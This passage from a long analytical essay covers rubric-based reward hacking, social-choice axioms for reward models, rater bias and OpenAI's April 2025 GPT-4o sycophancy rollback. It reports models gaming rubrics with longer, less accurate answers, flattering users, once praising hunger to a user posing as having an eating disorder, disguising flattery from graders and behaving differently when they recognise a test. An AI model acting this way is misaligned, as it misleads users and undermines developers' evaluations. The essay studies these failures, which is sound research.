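Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further. But only the criteria vary, and the same judge still scores those that remain.

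### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate mistakes in applying a rubric from omissions in the rubric. They compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the trained model's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

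With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both often gave full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. The estimate is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections, and it misses any error that the whole panel shares with the training judge.

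Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They measured how likely the trained model was to write the same answers without the rubric as it wrote with it. This measure followed the panel's scores closely and peaked at about the same time. However, it can't detect what a rubric omits, because answers written to the rubric are its standard.

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omissions from the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel of three models using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower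 for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The rubrics partly explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. A longer answer could therefore meet more criteria while making more false claims, much as the school raised its reading and arithmetic scores by cutting play. Adding judges who apply the same rubric would only confirm the result.

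The judgments without rubrics also came from language models, so they may be the ones that were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel isn't ground truth, and they ran each training setup only once. But language-model judges are known to favor long answers, and here they preferred the original model's shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

*RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes existing remedies because they act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. It proposes repairing the rubric before training. Developers could add penalties for false or irrelevant statements, but listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong.

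## Raters who all prefer the same answer

Reward models and AI judges stand in for human raters, so weak Pareto also applies to the raters' own comparisons. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the trained reward model should presumably score that answer higher, but common training methods can produce one that scores it lower. Whether a reward model should always follow the raters is a separate question, because they can all prefer a wrong answer.

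### Unanimity as a minimum standard

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) treats raters as voters and applies Arrow's conditions to them, including weak Pareto. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues examine whether the usual training methods meet such conditions. They consider weak Pareto a basic requirement because every standard voting method satisfies it. In their view, Bradley–Terry fitting belongs to a tradition that treats disagreement as noise around a common truth, and axioms are a better test when people legitimately differ in their values.

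Perfect agreement is rare when there are many raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) accept this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, but still consider ignoring unanimity a defect, because unanimity is the strongest consensus raters can express. A method that reverses a unanimous preference does worse than any ordinary voting rule.

Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward fitted to raters' comparisons can score an answer below one that every rater likes less. A linear reward describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Often a language model supplies the features, and developers use the comparisons only to choose the weights. The result holds for Bradley–Terry fitting and many similar methods.

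### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

The simplest cause is that the features can't express what the raters want. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three answers that differ on a single feature. Suppose that feature is length, with values of 0, 1 and 2 for short, medium and long answers. Every rater likes the medium answer best and the short one least. A linear reward has to rise or fall steadily with length, so it can't put the medium answer first. Bradley–Terry fitting gives the short, medium and long answers scores of 0, 0.76 and 1.51, so the long one ranks first.

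Ge and colleagues' result is more surprising because it holds even when some choice of weights would satisfy every unanimous preference. Suppose five raters compare every pair of the four answers below. Four raters always prefer the answer with more sources, and the fifth always prefers the shorter one. The reward can depend on both features. The last column gives the scores from Bradley–Terry fitting.

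| Answer | Words | Sources | Rank for four raters | Rank for the fifth | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1.97 |
| B | 550 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.06 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 |

All five raters prefer D to C because D is shorter and has a source, but C gets the higher reward score. The fitted weights are about 0.175 per 100 words and 0.046 per source, so the reward increases with length even though no rater likes length for its own sake.

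This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six comparisons. When raters split four to one, the best-fitting lead is about 1.39 points. For B to lead C by that much on sources alone, each source would have to add about 0.69 points. A would then lead B by more than 12 points, which would imply near-certain agreement that A is better, although the fifth rater disagrees. The fitted weight on sources is therefore small, and length puts B above C and D. D's extra source then raises its score by less than its missing 50 words lower it.

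A reward that counted only sources would have ranked all four answers as the majority does, with D above C. Giving each answer its own unrestricted score would have produced the same ranking. With separate scores, as Halpern and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by how often they win, which is the Borda count. Here A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 9, D wins 7 and C wins 2. But separate scores are useless for an answer nobody has rated, and the purpose of a reward model is to score new answers.

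### Richer rewards and better comparisons

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible formula doesn't guarantee success. Polynomials can include squares and products of features, but the paper proves that the failure remains possible for any fixed degree. The proof uses two features, three voters and enough answers that the polynomial can't set each answer's score independently. Eight answers are enough for degree 2, and 112 for degree 10. The paper proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on the size of the parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to the transformers behind language models.

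Their voters can be written principles instead of people, as when developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. They consider the standard more relevant here, because a few principles agree more often than a large panel of raters. But principles are criteria, so their agreement should settle the choice only if the list is complete and whoever applies them does so correctly.

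Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons. A comparison's direction is how the two answers' features differ, and its length is how much they differ. Directions that appear often and comparisons with large differences have more influence on the weights. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction evenly and all have the same length, provided at least two voters want different things. If the lengths vary, covering every direction evenly is not enough.

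This setting is idealized, but the idea also works in the example. If the raters compared C and D three times as often as every other pair, the fit would rank D above C. Developers could reweight the comparisons they already have, or collect new ones for pairs that have few.

Ge and colleagues keep the comparisons but replace the fitting method. They fill the ranking from the top. For each place, they consider only the answers that some choice of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and pick the one that beats the most others by majority vote. This works if each rater's own ranking follows from some set of weights, a condition the raters in the medium-length example don't meet.

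Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. Their method allows each answer a small adjustment to its linear score, searches for weights that need little adjustment and get few comparisons wrong, and then discards the adjustments. They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements by a language model on a topic for deliberation. In samples of 500 topics, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. (They also report an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say that it can be corrected.)

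Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore occur with real data, though not often. The percentages describe comparisons that the researchers used for fitting, so they don't measure how either method would do on new statements. They also don't measure whether the groups' opinions were any good.

### When raters share a mistake

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an analysis of existing preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. The paper takes this as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

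The finding concerns how often raters favor agreement, so it shows a common bias but not unanimous error. How often a whole panel errs also depends on whether its members err on the same questions. Suppose raters choose the worse answer 20% of the time on average. If they err independently, all five members of a panel choose it on about three questions in 10,000. If instead one question in five misleads everybody and the rest mislead nobody, all five choose it on 20% of questions. To distinguish these cases, a study would have to report how often whole panels are wrong as well as the average error rate.

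An error can change how a model behaves even if only a majority of raters share it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this effect from the raters to the trained model. In the idealized form of reinforcement learning it analyzes, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

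Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, which corresponds to a 73% majority among raters. After training with $\beta = 1$, the model agrees 54% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ it agrees 90% of the time. Training has a much smaller effect on a model that rarely agrees with the false belief beforehand. With $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed 1% of the time would agree just under 3% of the time after training.

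Strong optimization gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can increase sycophancy even if answers that correct the user score better on average. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement, and that behavior shifted accordingly in every configuration they tried. They measured how far the rewards favored agreement, so the experiments support their account of how training amplifies a bias but don't show how often all the raters on a panel share a bias.

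The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. Suppose every rater prefers a false, agreeable answer to a true one, and the learned reward favors the false answer by half a point. A penalty of one point would put the true answer first. This would improve the reward but violate weak Pareto, because every rater prefers the false answer.

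Shapira and Procaccia also helped prove the 2024 theorem, which is consistent with the penalty. The theorem is about whether a reward reproduces the raters' unanimous verdict, while the penalty is for cases in which that verdict shouldn't be followed. A reward that ranks C above D reverses the raters' verdict because of the features of A and B, regardless of the merits of C or D. Even if the raters were wrong, such a poor fit would correct them only by luck.

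### Authority over tastes

Whether to follow a unanimous verdict depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles: raters may apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how a system behaves because they represent the public. Designers can overrule unanimous raters who are only extending the designers' judgment. They can't overrule a representative panel with authority in the same way, because the panel's decision gives them a reason to act even if they think it is mistaken.

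Coyne finds the first role in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers described their work as "aligning to our preferences". They chose raters partly for agreeing with them, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. When such a panel is unanimous, some of the agreement comes from how the researchers chose the raters.

The case for obeying unanimity is strongest when people choose for themselves. If five friends share an assistant and all prefer its informal tone, nobody else has the standing to tell them they are mistaken. Hired raters don't have this authority over users. They are more like Nehring's trustees, who share responsibility for somebody else's interests. Their tastes are evidence of what users would like, but five raters from one city may all enjoy jokes that most users would find tiresome. Coyne argues that a panel could acquire authority if it were a random or representative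 sample of the population and the designers agreed to be bound by it.

Amartya Sen proved that authority over one's own affairs can conflict with unanimity. Mishra applies Sen's theorem to raters, using an example about three descriptions of a political party. His example doesn't produce the conflict, because one rater's ranking satisfies every condition. A variation on Sen's original story does produce the conflict. Suppose an assistant writes a daily summary for Ann and Bob and can add a joke to one copy or to neither.

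- Ann would most like no joke. Failing that, she would rather have it in her own copy than let Bob enjoy it.
- Bob would most like it in Ann's copy, where he thinks it would do her good, then in his own, and least of all nowhere.

If Ann and Bob each decide about their own copy, no joke ranks above a joke for Ann, and a joke for Bob ranks above no joke. But both would rather see the joke in Ann's copy than in Bob's, so the three rankings form a cycle. It seems reasonable to give Bob the joke and leave Ann's copy alone, against their unanimous preference, because neither has authority over the other's copy.

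### Facts, code and the cost of a hard rule

Agreement among raters does not make a factual claim true. Suppose five raters read two programs and all prefer the tidy one to the messy one, but the tidy program crashes whenever a file is empty. Running it on an empty file reveals the crash, and the developer should reward the program that works, despite the raters' preference. Unanimous agreement is still useful when no test contradicts it. If five programmers all dislike a program that passes every test, the most likely explanation may be that the tests miss a problem.

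Many factual questions have no such test. A developer who overrules unanimous raters then needs a reason to think she knows better, and she may be the biased one. This is a good argument for following the raters by default, particularly if they are experts who worked separately. The argument is much weaker if something they all saw could have misled them. To check for flattery, she could hide the user's opinion from a second panel and see whether it reaches the same verdict. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but shared mistakes also raise agreement.

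Enforcing weak Pareto without exception would make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose a reward has one weight for accuracy and one for agreeing with the user, and five raters judge ten questions. For each question, they choose between an accurate answer that corrects the user and an inaccurate one that agrees. On nine questions, four of the five choose the accurate answer. On the tenth, which is about an unfamiliar subject, all five choose the inaccurate answer that agrees with the user.

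Of the 50 votes, 36 are for accuracy, so Bradley–Terry fitting gives accuracy a larger weight than agreement with the user, by 0.94 points. But on the one question about an unfamiliar subject, every rater prefers the answer that agrees with the user. The answers differ only in accuracy and agreement, so a rule that must respect every unanimous preference has to give agreement the larger weight. It would then favor the inaccurate answer on all ten questions. Adding a feature for unfamiliar subjects would let the rule favor the accurate answer on the other nine, but the model would still learn to flatter users about subjects that raters don't understand.

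The standard is more useful as a check on how well a reward fits the raters' preferences. Developers can search for unanimous preferences that the reward reverses and find out why. If the cause is a missing feature or thin data, they should fix it whatever the question was about, because they need to know what their raters said before they can decide whether to follow them. That decision depends on the subject. A unanimous choice can be binding if it concerns the raters' own tastes, or if the raters legitimately represent the people affected. On facts and code, unanimity creates only a presumption that the choice is right, which a failed test or a known source of bias can defeat.

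This requires developers to know which kind of question they asked. Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and choosing the raters, instructions and aggregation method for each. A single question about which answer is better can hide a disagreement between dimensions. Five raters might all choose a flattering answer for its friendly tone, yet rate it less accurate than the alternative when asked separately about accuracy. The developer would then see that the criteria conflict and have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a friendly tone. If the answer had also convinced the raters that it was true, the separate ratings would all favor it too, and the developer would need evidence from outside the panel.

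## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good test results and a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off. The criteria therefore all favored the update, unless the testers' impressions count as a criterion.

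### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the withdrawal, and a copy on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates it to 29 April. A longer post of 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the sequence of events:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout finished. The post's opening gives only this date.
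- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The weekdays match the calendar, and the two posts are consistent. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also reports the release date and the Sunday decision. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

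According to the investigation, ChatGPT told users they were geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more troubling case, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

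These examples show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and most people may well have liked the new version, as the trial suggested. Users have some authority over the tone they enjoy, but someone who asks whether to open a café presumably also wants to know if it will fail.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

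Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users, like hired raters, sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

An extra signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 6 points and a flattering one 4, while thumbs ratings give them 3 and 7. If the thumbs ratings have a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the honest reply wins by 6.75 to 5.75. If they have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 11 to 9, even though the primary signal still favors the honest one. So if OpenAI's assessment is right, its reward signals conflicted during training, and the weighted total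 hid the conflict.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI describes four kinds of check on an update:

| Check | What it measured | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared test sets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
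| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and has people try to provoke harmful behavior, but it doesn't say whether it did so for this update.

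Weak Pareto requires the new version to beat the old one on every criterion. Even leaving out the testers, these results don't show that it did, because OpenAI published no scores. The two versions may also have tied on safety, since safety evaluations measure whether a model meets a standard and both may have met it. The stronger version of the rule fits the case better because it also covers options that tie on some criteria.

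### How a flattering model could pass

OpenAI states that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail. Flattery probably raised the A/B results, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The tests counted thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. The model could be expected to do well in them whether or not it had become more useful, so the tests weren't an independent check.

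Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a further stage of selection. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. If flattery made users prefer the answers or return more often, OpenAI selected for it twice, first in training and then in choosing among the finished versions.

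Another inference is that the model passed most of the other evaluations because flattery didn't affect the results. A reply that calls a question brilliant and then solves the equation correctly will still pass a math test. Safety evaluations that focus on malicious users will reveal little about whether a model praises a well-meaning user's bad plan. OpenAI says its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which supports this explanation, but it hasn't published the tests.

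The role of the thumbs signal is uncertain too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users liked. In its own post, OpenAI is more cautious and blames a combination of changes. Retraining the model with all the changes except the thumbs signal would help separate the causes, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

### Counting the testers

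The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. Even so, the warning described in the newspaper is much more specific than "slightly off" suggests.

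The quantitative measures came close to agreeing on release, but the testers' judgment conflicted with them. If that judgment counts as a criterion, no Pareto rule required OpenAI to launch the update. Torcetrapib's trials were similar, since the readings agreed only if blood pressure was excluded.

OpenAI considered whether the testers' subjective warnings alone justified holding back the update, and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The managers seem to have recognized that the evidence conflicted and given the testers too little weight, which is a different mistake from trusting a unanimous result.

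How much weight OpenAI should have given its testers' misgivings at the time depends on how often testers also have misgivings about harmless updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the harmful ones and about 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Their unease then raises the probability that an update is harmful from 10% to 31%, which could justify another week of testing but probably not abandoning the update. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well, so we can't calculate the real figure. If any misgiving from anybody counts as a criterion, the criteria will hardly ever agree, so a company has to decide whose judgment counts before it sees the results.

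The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse than the school inspectors' failure to measure play. The inspectors may never have thought of measuring it, but OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI's launch checks were incomplete by its own standard. A test was also feasible, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

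### Making behavior a reason to block a launch

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. The second post promised changes to the launch process:

- Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when A/B results look good.
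- Give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of the last promise. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for small updates, including an October 2026 update to two versions of GPT-6.

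The first promise changes how the criteria combine by letting one bad result block a new version, however well it does on the others. If testers had held such a veto in April 2025, they could have stopped HH, but the veto would not have helped if they had enjoyed the flattery too.

A blocking rule can also go wrong if it compares a model with a fixed limit. Suppose OpenAI blocks any model that is sycophantic in more than 10% of replies. The current model is sycophantic in 20%, and a new one is sycophantic in 15% and better at everything else. Blocking the new model would leave users with one that is worse in every respect. Weak Pareto ranks the new model higher, which is the better result if the measurements are sound.

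Something close to this problem arose when OpenAI withdrew HH and returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. GG may have been more balanced than HH, as OpenAI said, but withdrawing HH didn't end the sycophancy.

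### Sycophancy tests after the incident

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, included a test for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

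OpenAI also began testing for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of mental health and emotional reliance that check every reply in long simulated conversations. Such tests could detect a pattern that a thumbs rating on a single reply would miss. Astra did better on them than its predecessor.

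Anthropic reported that its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 included sycophancy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement on sycophancy over the previous Sonnet, but also slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

Testing for sycophancy has thus become normal at these two companies, but they don't share a standard test. OpenAI's offline scores are small decimals, while Anthropic's audit tool, Petri, scores behavior from 1 to 10 based on both frequency and severity. Researchers have also published tests, such as *PARROT* (2025), which rates how well models withstand persuasion. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examines how the tendency to yield depends on the task, the model and the pressure, which is a reason to be wary of reducing it to one number.

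### When the test becomes a target

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. That was a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes a later sycophancy score weaker evidence, just as training on thumbs ratings weakened the A/B test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both scores. The results from real conversations are better evidence than those from the fixed messages, but they could miss the same kinds of sycophancy that the grader misses.

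*GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against visible sycophancy may eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. Suppose 14 of every 100 replies flatter the user openly, 6 do so subtly, and the grader detects only open flattery. If training reduces open flattery to 5 replies but increases subtle flattery to 10, the measured rate falls by 64%, while the true rate falls by only 25%, from 20 replies to 15. If subtle flattery instead rises to 16, the total is 21, so the model flatters more than before despite its better score. The post still accepts that making GPT-4o's blatant sycophancy subtler was a large short-term improvement. There is no evidence yet that GPT-5 became more sycophantic in ways its tests missed.

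*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can also stop models from changing their answers when they should. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. A model that never backs down gets a perfect score on a test that counts only how often it gives in to mistaken users, but it leaves all 40 wrong answers uncorrected. A second test should therefore count justified corrections. Anthropic's separate measure of discouraging replies serves a similar purpose. It got slightly worse as sycophancy fell, so Anthropic could see a trade-off that a sycophancy score alone would have hidden.

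Commercial goals can conflict with reducing sycophancy. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A sycophancy test can show how much more sycophantic a friendlier model is, but OpenAI still has to decide how much sycophancy to accept in return for more users.

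Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, although the effect on its behavior had so far been modest. OpenAI says that if a model reasons about how it will be graded, developers can treat the test much like one the model saw in training. A low sycophancy score from such a test would be weaker evidence about ordinary conversations.

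Human testers can still notice things that scores don't show. A repost of a news article, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), reports that Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Its sycophancy scores, however, were very similar to those of earlier models. As with HH a year earlier, the testers' judgment differed from the scores, though this time there was a sycophancy test.

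Adding a test therefore closes a known gap, but the test stays informative only if developers limit how much they optimize for it. OpenAI built some of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after training ended, so those tests couldn't have influenced the training. A sycophancy test built the same way would be better evidence than a score the model had been trained on. It would lose some of that advantage if OpenAI used it to choose the best of many finished versions, as it did with the A/B test that selected HH.
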